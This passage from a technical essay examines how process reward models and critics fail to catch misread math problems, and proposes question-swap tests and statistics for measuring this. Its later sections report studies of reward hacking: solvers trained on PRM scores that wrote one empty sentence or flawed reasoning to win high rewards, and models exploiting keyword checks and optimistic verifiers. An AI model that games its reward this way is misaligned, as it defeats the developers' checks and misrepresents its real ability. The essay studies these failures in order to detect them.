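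This is odd, because a solution about Jeff's walk is at least as wrong for the question about the rope. One possible explanation is that a PRM compares the numbers in a solution with those in the question when the two are obviously about the same situation, but otherwise judges the solution by itself. Neither paper tests this directly.

If it is right, these PRMs use the question partly as a list of numbers to check the solution against. Such a check would catch a solver who copied 80 dollars as 90, but not JACKET, which uses the right numbers in the wrong roles, or PENS, which copies its numbers correctly but answers the wrong question.

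### Larger evaluators

These PRMs are small and open, and current frontier critics could be much better at using the question. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments on larger critics with mathematical solutions. In the closest test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored the helpfulness of responses to general requests, pairing each response with its own prompt and with four random prompts from the same collection.

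Across 13 evaluators with up to 72 billion parameters, a response scored highest with its own prompt 86% to 99% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Size made little difference, as the largest evaluator and one with 0.6 billion parameters both reached 99%. This test did not include the study's two Claude models.

Random prompts make the test easy, since an answer about gardening doesn't fit a request for a poem. On a second collection, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also used prompts on a related task that asked for something else. For six of the seven evaluators they report, random prompts lowered the score by 2.8 to 3.7 standard deviations, and related prompts lowered it by only 1.8 to 2.6. The seventh evaluator's scores fell by about 1.1 in both cases.

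These evaluators therefore respond to what a prompt asks for, but usually less strongly when the wrong prompt resembles the right one. A solver who misreads a problem may answer one that shares nearly every word with the original. The penalty for a misreading could therefore be even smaller, though we can't estimate it for mathematics from ratings of helpfulness.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (2025) suggests why some evaluators might underuse the prompt. Reward models usually learn by comparing a better and a worse response to the same prompt. The paper argues that a model can do well in training while neglecting the prompt if the responses alone often reveal which is better. A PRM can learn to rely on arithmetic for the same reason.

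One remedy is to reward an evaluator during training for relying on the prompt. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a second component to recover the prompt's intent from a response, and used that component's errors to guide the reward model. This resembles question reconstruction but takes place during training. The method raised accuracy on a general benchmark from 83.2% to 86.8%, but this result doesn't show whether the evaluator became better at catching misreadings.

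### A cleaner question swap

A better test would change what the question asks and leave everything else alone, including the numbers and the topic. PENS suits this well, because its solution is correct for a slightly different question. The problem needs a small rewrite so that both versions contain the 11:

> Maya buys 5 boxes of 12 pens and gives away 18. She has 11 bags that hold 6 pens each.

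One version then ends with "How many bags can she fill?" and the other ends with "How many more pens does she need to fill all the bags?" For both versions, the solution keeps its three calculations and ends with "The answer is 7". This is right for the first version but wrong for the second, where the answer is 24. The last line needs to omit the unit, because "7 bags" would give an evaluator an easy clue and "7 more pens" would be wrong in both versions.

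Similar swaps work for the other solutions:

| Solution | Version it answers correctly | Version it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| PENS, answer 7 | How many bags can she fill? | How many more pens does she need to fill all the bags? |
| PENS, missing step, answer 6 | She gives away 18 pencils | She gives away 18 pens |
| JACKET, answer 96 | The jacket costs 80 dollars before a 20% price rise. What does it cost afterwards? | The jacket costs 80 dollars after a 20% discount. What did it cost before? |

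The swap for the missing step changes one word. If Maya gives away pencils, she still has all 60 pens and needs 6 more to fill 11 bags, but she needs 24 more if she gives away pens. An evaluator that only matched numbers would treat both versions alike.

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) uses the same logic for a different purpose. It changes only a demographic detail in the prompt and keeps the response fixed, so any difference in score must come from the prompt. The paper found that a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters gave the same response higher scores under some versions of the prompt, and also gave a bonus to responses written for the version it was shown.

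Only an effect like the bonus would show that an evaluator had compared a solution with the question. In a simple swap, an evaluator could appear to succeed just because it favors one question. For instance, it might give higher scores to any solution of the bags question because that question is easier.

The way round this is to add a solution that is right for the other version. For PENS, it would calculate $60 - 18 = 42$, $11 \times 6 = 66$ and $66 - 42 = 24$. Let $r(B,7)$ be the score of the solution that answers 7 when the question is about bags, and $r(P,7)$ its score when the question is about pens. Then compute

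$$I = [r(B,7) - r(P,7)] - [r(B,24) - r(P,24)]$$

A general preference for the bags question raises $r(B,7)$ and $r(B,24)$ by the same amount, so it cancels, as does a preference for one of the solutions. Suppose the four scores, in the order of the formula, are 0.95, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.80. Both solutions score 0.10 higher with the bags question, although the one that answers 24 is wrong there, so $I = 0$ and there is no sign that the evaluator has matched answers to questions. The simple swap would show only the 0.10 fall for the solution that answers 7, which looks promising on its own.

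It would also help to reword the last sentence without changing its meaning, for example to "How many of the bags can she fill?" The verdict should stay the same. If it often changes, the evaluator is reacting to wording, and some of its apparent successes are probably luck.

### What to measure, and how precisely

The main measurement is whether the evaluator approves the solution in each version, which for a critic is its verdict. For a PRM, the developer has to set an approval threshold in advance using other problems, and should also report the change in raw scores. In PENS, the last line's score is worth recording separately because the swap makes only that line wrong.

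There are four possible outcomes for each pair:

| Approves when right | Approves when wrong | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | the evaluator detected the mismatch |
| yes | yes | it missed the mismatch |
| no | no | it objects to something else, or is too strict |
| no | yes | it was confused, or its verdict varies at random |

If we counted only how often an evaluator rejects the wrong version, one that rejects everything would get a perfect score. The share of pairs in which an evaluator approves the right version and rejects the wrong one avoids this problem, but can still include lucky guesses. An evaluator that tossed a coin for each verdict would get this result in 25% of pairs and the reverse in another 25%, so subtracting the second share from the first gives zero. This difference equals the approval rate for right versions minus the approval rate for wrong ones.

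Two hundred pairs would be enough for a useful first estimate. If an evaluator detects the mismatch in a share $d$ of $n$ pairs, the standard error, which measures the likely size of the sampling error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{d(1-d)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{200}} \approx 0.035$$

for a detection rate of 60%. The 95% interval would run from about 53% to 67%. That would easily distinguish an evaluator that usually uses the last sentence from one that almost never does. It would not reliably separate evaluators with true rates of 60% and 65%, and halving the error would take 800 pairs.

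The paired difference is slightly less precise because reversed results add noise. If 60% of pairs show detection and 5% show the reverse, the difference is 55 points and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60 + 0.05 - 0.55^2}{200}} \approx 0.042$$

or about 4 points.

These figures assume 200 different problems. It would be quicker to write 20 problems and make ten versions of each by changing the names and numbers, but an evaluator that misses one version of PENS will probably miss the others. If all ten versions always gave the same result, the 200 pairs would provide no more information than 20, and the standard error at 60% detection would rise to 11 points. The problems should also be new, since an evaluator may have memorised the answers to familiar ones.

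An evaluator that approves 7 in both versions may have ignored the last sentence of the problem or misunderstood it. Asking the evaluator to state what the problem wants before it judges the solution would help distinguish these cases. If it correctly states that Maya needs a number of pens but still approves 7, it understood the problem and made its mistake when comparing the solution with it.

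## Whether misreadings are missed more often than miscalculations

An evaluator that uses the question may still miss some kinds of error more than others. Judging whether evaluators are especially bad at catching misreadings requires separating how often solvers misread problems from how often evaluators approve the resulting solutions. If solvers misread more often than they miscalculate, most of the errors an evaluator misses could be misreadings even if it catches both kinds equally well.

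Researchers have counted solvers' misreadings several times, but nobody seems to have directly measured whether evaluators miss them more often than miscalculations. The closest experiments give conflicting results. Process reward models detect few missing conditions, but in an older test on word problems, calculation errors were the hardest to find.

### How often solvers misread problems

The most careful recent count comes from Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*. They gave the 5,000 test problems in MATH to Llama 3.3 70B and sorted 583 of its wrong solutions by hand into 21 classes. These are the most common, with two small classes merged into one:

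| Error | Number |
|---|---|
| Theorem used where it doesn't apply | 77 |
| Misread figure, table or chart | 69 |
| Wrong numerical calculation | 61 |
| Conclusion that doesn't follow | 57 |
| Ignored condition | 53 |
| Algebra slip | 39 |
| Wrong choice among the values derived | 38 |
| Right result, wrong value given as the answer | 37 |
| Misinterpreted condition | 32 |
| Invented condition | 31 |
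| Miscounting | 31 |

There were 135 errors in arithmetic and algebra, equal to 23.2% of the number of solutions. (Some solutions contain several errors, so the share of all errors is slightly lower.) There were 185 errors in understanding the problem, or 31.7%. Of these, 69 involve figures and the like, which are especially hard for a model that only processes text. In the other 116, the model ignored, invented or misinterpreted a condition, and these are nearly twice as numerous as wrong numerical calculations.

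One example of an ignored condition resembles the variant of PENS. A friend has at least 200 eggs, and packing them in boxes of 12 or boxes of 13 leaves one egg over. The task is to find the smallest possible number of eggs. The solution correctly finds that 156 is the smallest number divisible by both 12 and 13, adds 1 and answers 157. This ignores the minimum of 200 eggs, and the right answer is 313.

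If an evaluator missed 30% of misreadings and 30% of calculation errors, it would approve about 35 of the 116 misreadings and 18 of the 61 calculation errors. Someone who looked only at the approved solutions would find about twice as many misreadings as calculation errors and might wrongly conclude that the evaluator was worse at catching misreadings.

Misreadings made up an even larger share of errors in earlier counts for smaller models. In *LEMMA*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify the errors that four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters made on MATH. Misinterpreting the question was the most common type, at over 40% of errors for at least three of the models. In *Can LLMs understand Math?*, Singha Roy, Baral and colleagues (2025) clustered models' explanations of their own mistakes and got seven categories, two of which were complete and partial misunderstanding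 of the question.

Newer models may make a different mix of errors. In *EngTrace* (2025), three experts read 137 wrong answers to engineering problems from four models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 5. Calculation slips were the most common error for all four models, even though the labeling rule favored other categories. The experts gave each answer the first category that applied, and calculation was last on their list, so an answer with both a wrong setup and a wrong calculation counted as a setup error. Conceptual errors were rarer on easy problems than on harder ones. Engineering problems probably involve more numerical work than most MATH problems, so the comparison doesn't show that newer models have stopped misreading.

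### What PRMBench tests

The most detailed evidence on what evaluators miss comes from PRMBench, which Song and colleagues built from correct solutions in PRM800K. They had GPT-4o rewrite each solution to introduce a particular kind of fault, then checked a tenth of the results by hand and found more than 92% of those satisfactory. The benchmark has 6,216 problems, and its solutions average 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are faulty.

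The score for each category averages two F1 scores, one for recognising correct steps and one for recognising faulty ones. (F1 here balances how many flagged steps are really faulty against how many faulty steps get flagged, unlike the F1 in ProcessBench.) Since most steps are correct, an evaluator that approved everything would still score about 46. The table compares the Qwen PRM that PRISM later retrained with human volunteers, and gives the share of faulty steps that the PRM and GPT-4o caught:

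| Category | Planted fault | Score, Qwen PRM | Score, people | Caught by Qwen PRM | Caught by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | a needless step | 49.0 | 80.2 | 3.5% | 70.4% |
| Non-circular logic | a circular argument | 55.1 | 81.7 | 16.3% | 66.2% |
| Empirical soundness | a claim that contradicts established facts | 71.8 | 84.8 | 43.3% | 55.4% |
| Step consistency | a conflict between steps | 67.3 | 85.0 | 37.6% | 74.3% |
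| Domain consistency | a theory that doesn't hold in this case | 66.3 | 81.3 | 39.1% | 80.4% |
| Confidence invariance | a falsehood stated with confidence | 78.5 | 86.1 | 60.5% | 56.5% |
| Prerequisite sensitivity | a missing condition | 57.6 | 81.6 | 18.1% | 34.7% |
| Deception resistance | a subtly altered statement that looks right | 69.1 | 82.1 | 37.3% | 39.3% |
| Multi-solution consistency | none (a different correct solution) | 99.7 | 96.2 | – | – |

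None of these categories consists of plain miscalculations, so PRMBench can't show whether misreadings are harder to catch than them. Three of the categories resemble the conceptual errors in JACKET and PENS. A missing condition is the error in the variant of PENS, a theory that doesn't hold is an unsuitable concept, and a subtly altered statement might include a misread quantity.

The Qwen PRM caught 18.1% of the steps with a missing condition and 60.5% of the confident falsehoods. It accepted at least 92% of correct steps in every category, so it wasn't simply stricter in some categories than in others. People did nearly as well on missing conditions as on the other faults, which suggests the missing conditions were clear enough to find.

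GPT-4o caught 80.4% of errors that applied a theory where it doesn't hold, its highest rate, but only 34.7% of missing conditions. Leaving aside needless and circular steps, the other three proprietary models that Song and colleagues tested and a larger Qwen PRM also caught missing conditions less often than any other fault. These evaluators therefore have particular trouble with missing conditions, not with conceptual errors as a group.

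### When calculation errors were harder to find

In the one experiment that compares something like misreadings with plain miscalculations, models missed the miscalculations more often, which is the opposite of what many would expect. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 plant a single error in each of a set of correct solutions to word problems, making 200 flawed solutions for each of nine error types. They then asked models whether each solution contained an error, sometimes adding a further task such as naming the wrong step or correcting it.

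The table shows how often the models noticed that something was wrong. The last column averages six models, including the two shown:

| Planted error | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 68.1% | 36.6% | 43.0% |
| Unit conversion | 98.8% | 35.4% | 53.5% |
| Counting | 95.5% | 51.8% | 56.9% |
| Contradictory step | 93.4% | 64.0% | 61.7% |
| Missing step | 93.5% | 52.5% | 63.8% |
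| Formula confusion | 99.5% | 62.9% | 64.5% |
| Value that doesn't match the problem | 98.6% | 58.1% | 64.8% |
| Wrong operator | 98.8% | 61.9% | 68.2% |
| Invented statement | 96.8% | 64.5% | 68.2% |

GPT-4 missed almost a third of the calculation errors but hardly any of the mismatched values or invented statements. Every solution in this test was wrong, so a model that rejected every solution would have scored 100%, which makes the absolute rates hard to interpret. But a general tendency to reject solutions should raise all nine rates, so it doesn't explain why GPT-4 caught calculation errors least often.

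This is partly because these models date from 2023 and early 2024, and arithmetic was often difficult for them. A calculator would let an evaluator catch nearly all arithmetic errors, but it would not help with JACKET.

The planted misreadings were also easy to catch. With a mismatched value, for example, a solution might give Maya 6 boxes of pens when the problem gives her 5, and an evaluator can catch the error by comparing numbers. JACKET instead uses the right number in the wrong role. JACKET and PENS would both count as a "semantic comprehension error," a category Li and colleagues leave to future work.

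The models were also much better at noticing errors than at naming their type. They correctly identified a missing step as such only 2.9% of the time on average. On the GSM8K problems, GPT-3.5 most often labelled a missing step as a calculation error, in about 38% of cases. A developer who relied on such labels to learn what evaluators miss would conclude that missing steps were very rare.

### Planted errors and natural ones

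Both experiments plant errors in correct solutions, and planted errors can differ from real misreadings. A solver who misreads a problem usually writes working that is consistent with the misreading, whereas a model that edits a finished solution may leave traces of the original.

An example from PRMBench shows how obvious the traces of a planted error can be. The solution correctly reduces a problem to a product of sines, but the planted lines then introduce the formula for a sum of sines, which is true but useless here. After six lines of this, the solution states that the step "doesn't help us compute the original product of sines", gives the right answer anyway and adds that the mistake made no difference. A solver who had really confused sums with products would have carried on to a wrong answer.

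Even so, the PRM from Math-Shepherd scored the first four planted lines between 72 and 79 out of 100, similar to its scores for many of the correct lines. The planted lines state a true formula and apply it correctly, so this is a small example of an evaluator approving valid working that doesn't fit the problem.

Li and colleagues also found that the stronger models detected an error more easily when the solution stopped at the wrong step than when it continued to an answer. If consistent later steps make an error look more plausible, natural misreadings should be harder to catch than planted ones.

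However, planted omissions could be harder to detect than natural ones in another respect. GPT-4o may have removed a technical condition that hardly affects the solution, such as a reminder that a denominator isn't zero. An evaluator that overlooked this might still notice that a solution had left out Maya's 18 pens. The 18.1% rate for missing conditions could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate for misreadings.

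Collecting errors from solvers avoids these problems only if the solvers work normally. Some researchers make a model's output more random to get more varied mistakes. Pan and colleagues found that this produced nonsensical text that rarely appeared in the same models' ordinary output. An evaluator could easily reject such text without understanding the problem.

### Correct answers to the wrong question

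No benchmark seems to isolate the error in PENS, where the solution correctly answers a different question from the one asked. Neither PRMBench nor the counts by Yoshida and colleagues have a category for it, though some of the 38 solutions that gave the wrong value from those they had derived may be examples. Two results come closest to testing for it. RCoT found five of the eight misread questions in the sample used by Xue and colleagues, and Aletheia's verifier passed 50 solutions to unintended versions of Erdős problems. Neither result shows how often an ordinary step-scoring evaluator misses the error.

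Benchmarks with natural errors generally record where an error is but not what kind it is. This is true of ProcessBench and of Hard2Verify, a harder successor whose 200 proofs Barkallah and colleagues used in their tests of context. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) uses both benchmarks and distinguishes verifiers that name the wrong step from those that make other mistakes, but it classifies the verifier's mistakes rather than the solver's.

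Nobody seems to have published ProcessBench scores for the frontier models of late 2026. Among PRMs, the Qwen PRM from early 2025 still had the best overall result in Gan and colleagues' September 2026 comparison, although their own PRM beat it by 4.2% on the MATH problems. The best recent evidence on frontier critics comes from the university-level proofs of Kong and colleagues. Few of the errors that GPT-5.5 approved there were misreadings, but this doesn't show what share of all misreadings it missed.

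The solutions that Yoshida and colleagues labelled would allow a direct comparison. Researchers could run an evaluator on the 116 misread conditions and the 135 errors in arithmetic and algebra, leave out solutions that contain both, and count how many of each it approves. Suppose it approved 50% of the misreadings and 35% of the others. If few solutions had to be left out, the standard error of the difference would be

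$$\sqrt{\frac{0.50 \times 0.50}{116}+\frac{0.35 \times 0.65}{135}} \approx 0.062$$

or about 6 points. A gap of 15 points would therefore stand out from sampling error, but a gap of 5 points would not. The researchers would also need to check that the misreadings didn't come mainly from harder problems or appear later in the solutions. And the result would apply to the errors of one older solver, so a newer one would need its own set of labels.

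### Catching more errors by rejecting more steps

A miss rate means little without the rate at which the evaluator rejects correct work. Agrawal and colleagues collected both rates on PRMBench for several evaluators. The last column subtracts the share of faulty steps accepted from the share of correct steps accepted, so an evaluator that judged at random would get zero:

| Evaluator | Correct steps accepted | Faulty steps caught | Difference in acceptance |
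|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen PRM | 95.4% | 30.7% | 26 points |
| ThinkPRM | 83.3% | 50.9% | 34 points |
| GenPRM | 52.3% | 73.9% | 26 points |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% | 41 points |

GenPRM caught more than twice as many faulty steps as the Qwen PRM, but it also rejected nearly half of the correct ones. The two were equally good at telling faulty steps from correct ones by the measure in the last column. GenPRM may be better than this suggests, because its PRMBench score here is 50.5, while the GPRM paper reports 67.4 for a model of the same name and size.

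The Qwen PRM's 30.7% also understates its ability to find errors, because PRMBench counts needless steps as faulty. In one example, the planted fault is a line that repeats the calculation 1.50/1200 = 0.00125 to confirm it. The line is true and harmless, so it is reasonable for a PRM that judges correctness to approve it. Without the categories for needless and circular steps, the Qwen PRM would have caught about 38% of faulty steps, which is still low.

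Strict evaluators can be especially likely to reject correct solutions that look unusual. Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *Beyond the Answer Key*, tested this with equations as simple as $4x+7=2x-5$. The usual first step is to subtract $2x$ from both sides. An unusual solution might first double both sides to get $8x+14=4x-10$, which is unnecessary but valid. Three open reasoning models, with 14 to 20 billion parameters, accepted 92% to 98% of valid solutions in the usual form but rejected 75.6% to 85.3% of valid unusual ones.

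A third of the unusual solutions multiplied both sides by an expression containing $x$ or squared them. These steps can introduce false answers, so the solutions included a check of every candidate answer. Rejecting some of these solutions would be understandable. But even if the most lenient model rejected all of them, it must also have rejected at least 63% of the rest, which used only safe steps such as doubling both sides.

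Mazdarani and Toxtli then trained the models on valid and invalid solutions of both kinds. Some of the training used explanations that Gemini had rewritten, and some of the tests took a majority vote over seven verdicts. These are the results on unusual solutions for two of the models:

| Model | Valid solutions accepted | Caught: error and wrong answer | Caught: error but right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
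| GPT-OSS 20B, untrained | 24.4% | 71.7% | 72.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, rewritten explanations | 94.7% | 79.4% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 16.1% | 68.1% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, rewritten explanations | 85.6% | 29.4% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, original explanations and vote | 73.3% | 91.1% | 89.2% |

Before training, GPT-OSS 20B accepted 24.4% of the valid solutions and 28.3% of those with a wrong answer, so its verdicts didn't help tell them apart. Training on rewritten explanations made Qwen3-14B accept most valid solutions, but also most invalid ones. The last row shows that training can avoid this trade-off, at least when the test uses the same kinds of unusual step as the training.

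Making evaluators stricter about misreadings could also make them reject correct solutions, because a correct solution can look very much like a misread one. One could solve JACKET by noting that 80 dollars is four fifths of the original price, so a fifth is 80/4 = 20 dollars and the original price is 80 + 20 = 100 dollars. Like the wrong solution, this one calculates a fifth of a price and adds it to 80. An evaluator that had learned to reject that pattern would reject both, so its training would need to include solutions like this one, labelled as correct.

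## What missed errors do when the evaluator selects or trains solutions

Selection and training both favour solutions that the evaluator approves, so an error it regularly misses can come to make up most of the remaining mistakes. Selection removes the errors that the evaluator catches, which leaves the missed ones as a larger share of the rest. Training can also teach the solver to make the missed errors more often.

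### The limit on best-of-N selection

Agrawal and colleagues derive a limit for an evaluator that either approves or rejects each solution. Let $p$ be the share of the solver's solutions that are right and $a$ the share of wrong ones that the evaluator approves. Assume the evaluator approves every right solution and the developer picks at random among the approved ones.

The evaluator then approves a share $q = p+(1-p)a$ of all solutions, and $p/q$ of those are right. The chance that it approves at least one of $N$ solutions is $1-(1-q)^N$, so the accuracy of selection is

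$$P_N=\left[1-(1-q)^N\right]\frac{p}{q}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{p}{p+(1-p)a}$$

as $N$ grows. Sampling more solutions makes it likelier that there is an approved one to pick, but it doesn't change the mix of right and wrong among them.

Here is an invented case. A solver is right 60% of the time, and half of its wrong solutions contain a miscalculation while the other half misread the problem. The evaluator approves 5% of the miscalculated solutions and 70% of the misread ones. Out of 1,000 solutions:

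| Kind of solution | Written | Approved | Share of approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 600 | 600 | 80% |
| Miscalculated | 200 | 10 | 1.3% |
| Misread | 200 | 140 | 18.7% |

Accuracy stops rising at 80%, and choosing among four solutions already brings it to 79.7%. Misreadings make up half of the wrong solutions but 93% of the wrong solutions that the evaluator approves. Selection therefore almost eliminates miscalculations but only lowers the chance of choosing a misread solution from 20% to 18.7%.

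Catching every miscalculation would raise the limit only to 81%. Halving the approval rate for misreadings, to 35%, would raise it to 88%.

Agrawal and colleagues also conclude that rejecting right solutions only slows the approach to the limit. That is true if the evaluator never approves a wrong solution. Otherwise, if it rejects a share $b$ of the right ones, the limit becomes

$$\frac{p(1-b)}{p(1-b)+(1-p)a}$$

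In the invented case, rejecting 30% of correct solutions would lower the limit from 80% to 74%. A stricter evaluator therefore helps only if it reduces approvals of wrong solutions by a larger proportion than approvals of correct ones.

### Scores and votes instead of approvals

Most PRMs give scores, so the developer seldom has to pick at random. If right solutions usually score higher than misread ones, accuracy can exceed the limit. But if a misreading scores even slightly higher, sampling more solutions makes the result worse. Suppose a PRM always gives the misread solution of JACKET 0.96 and the right one 0.95. The developer will then select the misreading whenever it appears. If the solver misreads the problem 20% of the time, a set of 16 candidates will include the misreading 97% of the time.

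In their own tests, Agrawal and colleagues added up the scores of all solutions with the same answer and chose the answer with the highest total. This vote would work well in the invented case, since right solutions greatly outnumber approved misreadings. However, misreadings often lead to the same answer, while miscalculations tend to give scattered ones. If the wording of JACKET led the solver to 96 in 60% of attempts and the solver reached the correct answer, 100, in only 30%, an evaluator that approved 70% of the misreadings would give 96 a higher total than 100, and with enough samples the vote would almost always be wrong.

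### Random and systematic errors

For training, it matters whether the evaluator's errors are random. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call errors random if their probability depends only on whether the solution is right, and systematic if it also depends on the content of the question and solution.

If an evaluator approves 70% of misread solutions, the effect on training depends on whether its errors are random or consistent. If it approved each misreading at random with a 70% chance, misreadings would receive an average reward of 0.7 and correct solutions would receive 1. Training would still favour the right reading, though less strongly. If it always approved some misreadings and always rejected others, each approved misreading would receive 1, the same as a correct solution, so the reward would not favour the right reading of those problems.

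An evaluator that misses a misreading once will usually miss it again, because the mistake comes from how the evaluator connects particular words with particular calculations. The verifier that Kong and colleagues ran repeatedly also tended to miss the same errors each time, though few of the errors in the proofs it checked were misreadings.

Egashira and colleagues tested both kinds of error by training small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can check every answer. Random errors mostly delayed learning. The researchers also made the checker approve any output that contained a chosen word. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such errors, gives the final accuracy as 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". The model trained with "Certainly" added the word to mostly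 sound solutions, while the one trained with "python" wrote Python-like code and made up the output.

The error rate at the start of training predicted the result poorly. When the checker approved answers close to the right one, learning stalled. An asymmetric version of this fault made accuracy collapse, even though it caused fewer errors at first than the symmetric version. Random errors can also do harm. Gupta and Joshi cite a Llama model that collapsed when 30% of its rewards were reversed.

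A misreading is harder to exploit than a keyword, because the solver can't add it to every solution. Misreading an easy problem also gains the solver little, since the right reading earns the same reward. The solver has an incentive to misread when the misread problem is easier than the real one. Suppose a solver can solve the intended problem 10% of the time and an easier version 90% of the time. If the evaluator approves correct solutions to either version, misreading the problem earns nine times the reward on average.

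This incentive is plausible, since many of Aletheia's solutions to Erdős problems answered unintended, trivial versions of them. But none of these experiments trained a solver with an evaluator whose only fault was that it missed misreadings.

### Does the share of misreadings grow?

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when approved errors become a larger share of all approved solutions. They assume that the evaluator approves every right solution and that training steadily increases the approval rate. Let $G$ be the right solutions, $H$ the approved wrong ones and $N$ the rejected ones, and let $q$ now be the share of approved solutions that are wrong. For each group, let $\bar s$ be the direction of change in the solver's parameters that most increases the logarithm of the group's probability. The share $q$ grows exactly when

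$$(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)^{\top}(\bar s_G-\bar s_N)+q\,\lVert \bar s_H-\bar s_G\rVert^2>0$$

The first term measures whether learning to prefer correct solutions over rejected ones also favours wrong solutions that the evaluator approved over correct ones. The second term is never negative and grows with the share of wrong solutions among those that training reinforces.

In the simplest solver, with one adjustable number for each group, the first term is −1 and the squared length is 2, so the condition becomes $q > 1/2$. Training would therefore gradually reduce the share of approved errors in the invented case, where $q$ is 20%, but increase it on a problem that the solver usually misreads. Real solvers use the same parameters for many problems, so a tendency to take percentages of the visible price could spread from one problem to others.

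### Training on PRM scores alone

Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter solver on problems from a difficult American school competition, using PRM scores as the only reward. For each problem, training reinforced the attempts that scored above average, as in GPRM's second stage.

With the smallest Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The paper summarises these results as rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%.

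The solver exploited the two PRMs differently. With Skywork, it wrote elaborate but flawed reasoning. With Qwen, it stopped after one sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest-scoring step as the Qwen score for each solution, and this sentence makes no mathematical claim that could be penalised as false. This is an extreme version of PENS, in which every line is acceptable but the question remains unanswered.

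To measure how much of the Skywork gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained solver's solutions without changing the mathematics. On new problems, the average reward was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after it and 0.472 after the rewording. The rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% could still come from flawed content that the PRM favours rather than from better reasoning. In their earlier tests on ordinary solutions, rewording had changed scores very little, so those tests gave little warning that training could raise rewards through style.

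The problems were so hard for this solver that accuracy had little room to fall. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, provide a clearer test of harm by training a 1.5-billion-parameter solver with different rewards and testing it on easier problems. The PRISM results below come from the earlier paper on that method, which prints identical figures for the Qwen PRM:

| Reward during training | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
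|---|---|---|
| Check of the final answer | 71.1% | 39.8% |
| Qwen PRM alone | 31.2% | 14.2% |
| PRISM alone | 42.5% | 15.8% |
| Answer check, with the Qwen PRM used only when every attempt fails | 71.0% | 39.6% |

Reducing false positives helped, but with PRISM the solver still scored far below one trained on final answers. The damage was much smaller for a 7-billion-parameter solver, which scored 92.0% on GSM8K with the PRM alone and 92.3% with the answer check. Training on PRM scores therefore doesn't always cause a collapse, though it brought no benefit here.

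Scoring the solutions with a second PRM revealed some of the exploitation. On a set of hard problems, solutions from the solver trained on the Qwen PRM averaged 0.51 when scored by that PRM but only 0.03 when scored by Math-Shepherd's. This comparison can reveal flaws specific to one PRM, but it would miss a misreading that both PRMs score highly.

### An experiment with an exact measure of the reasoning

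It is usually hard to measure how far an evaluator's scores differ from the true quality of the reasoning. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, avoided this problem by using access rules instead of mathematics. The rules allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. A model must explain each decision by citing the features that caused it, and a program can calculate exactly which features those are.

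They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with several faulty verifiers while the exact program scored every explanation in parallel. The model scored 0.731 before this training. Where there are two figures, they come from separate runs:

| Verifier used as the reward | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
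| Checks only whether the explanation includes the relevant features | 0.692 |
| Misjudges 15% of features at random | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misjudges 30% of features at random | 0.641 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.714 |
| Has one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |

The verifiers in the second and third rows were optimistic, which means they scored explanations above their true value. The model exploited them by citing nearly every feature. In one case, it cited eight features when only three mattered, and neither verifier penalised the extra five. The verifier in the second row gave the trained model 0.940, while the model's true score fell to 0.667.

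The random misjudgments made the verifier pessimistic on average. They weakened the signal, and the model found no trick to exploit. But the final true scores were about as low as with the optimistic verifiers, so "dilution" was also harmful. Arunkumar and colleagues base their claim on damage relative to how often a verifier ranks a worse explanation above a better one. By that measure, optimistic verifiers did 2.3 times as much damage. A pessimistic verifier's low scores also alert the developer to a problem that an optimistic verifier's high scores would hide.

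The direction of these effects was more consistent than their size. In ten further runs with other models and settings, the verifier in the second row always caused some damage, but the amount ranged from 0.02 to 0.10 instead of 0.22. The ratio of optimistic to pessimistic damage was 3.2, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5.

An evaluator that approves misreadings is optimistic in this sense, so the experiment gives some reason to worry. The last row is more reassuring, because the verifier with a missing rule resembles an evaluator that has overlooked a condition, yet it did little harm. It still ranked most explanations correctly. An evaluator that misreads only a few problems might do little harm too.

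### Rewarding both steps and answers

Developers can also combine step rewards with an answer check. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a solver with half a billion parameters on GSM8K using five mixtures:

| Weight on steps | Weight on the answer | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 10% | 61.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 90% | 49.3% |
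| 0% | 100% | 53.8% |

Palandye and colleagues rewarded a step if its result matched a calculation in a reference solution. They didn't use a PRM, so their results don't contradict the failures of PRM-only training. The line $0.20 \times 80 = 16$ would earn no reward, because 16 doesn't appear in a correct solution of JACKET. Step rewards can therefore work well when they come from a correct reading of the problem.

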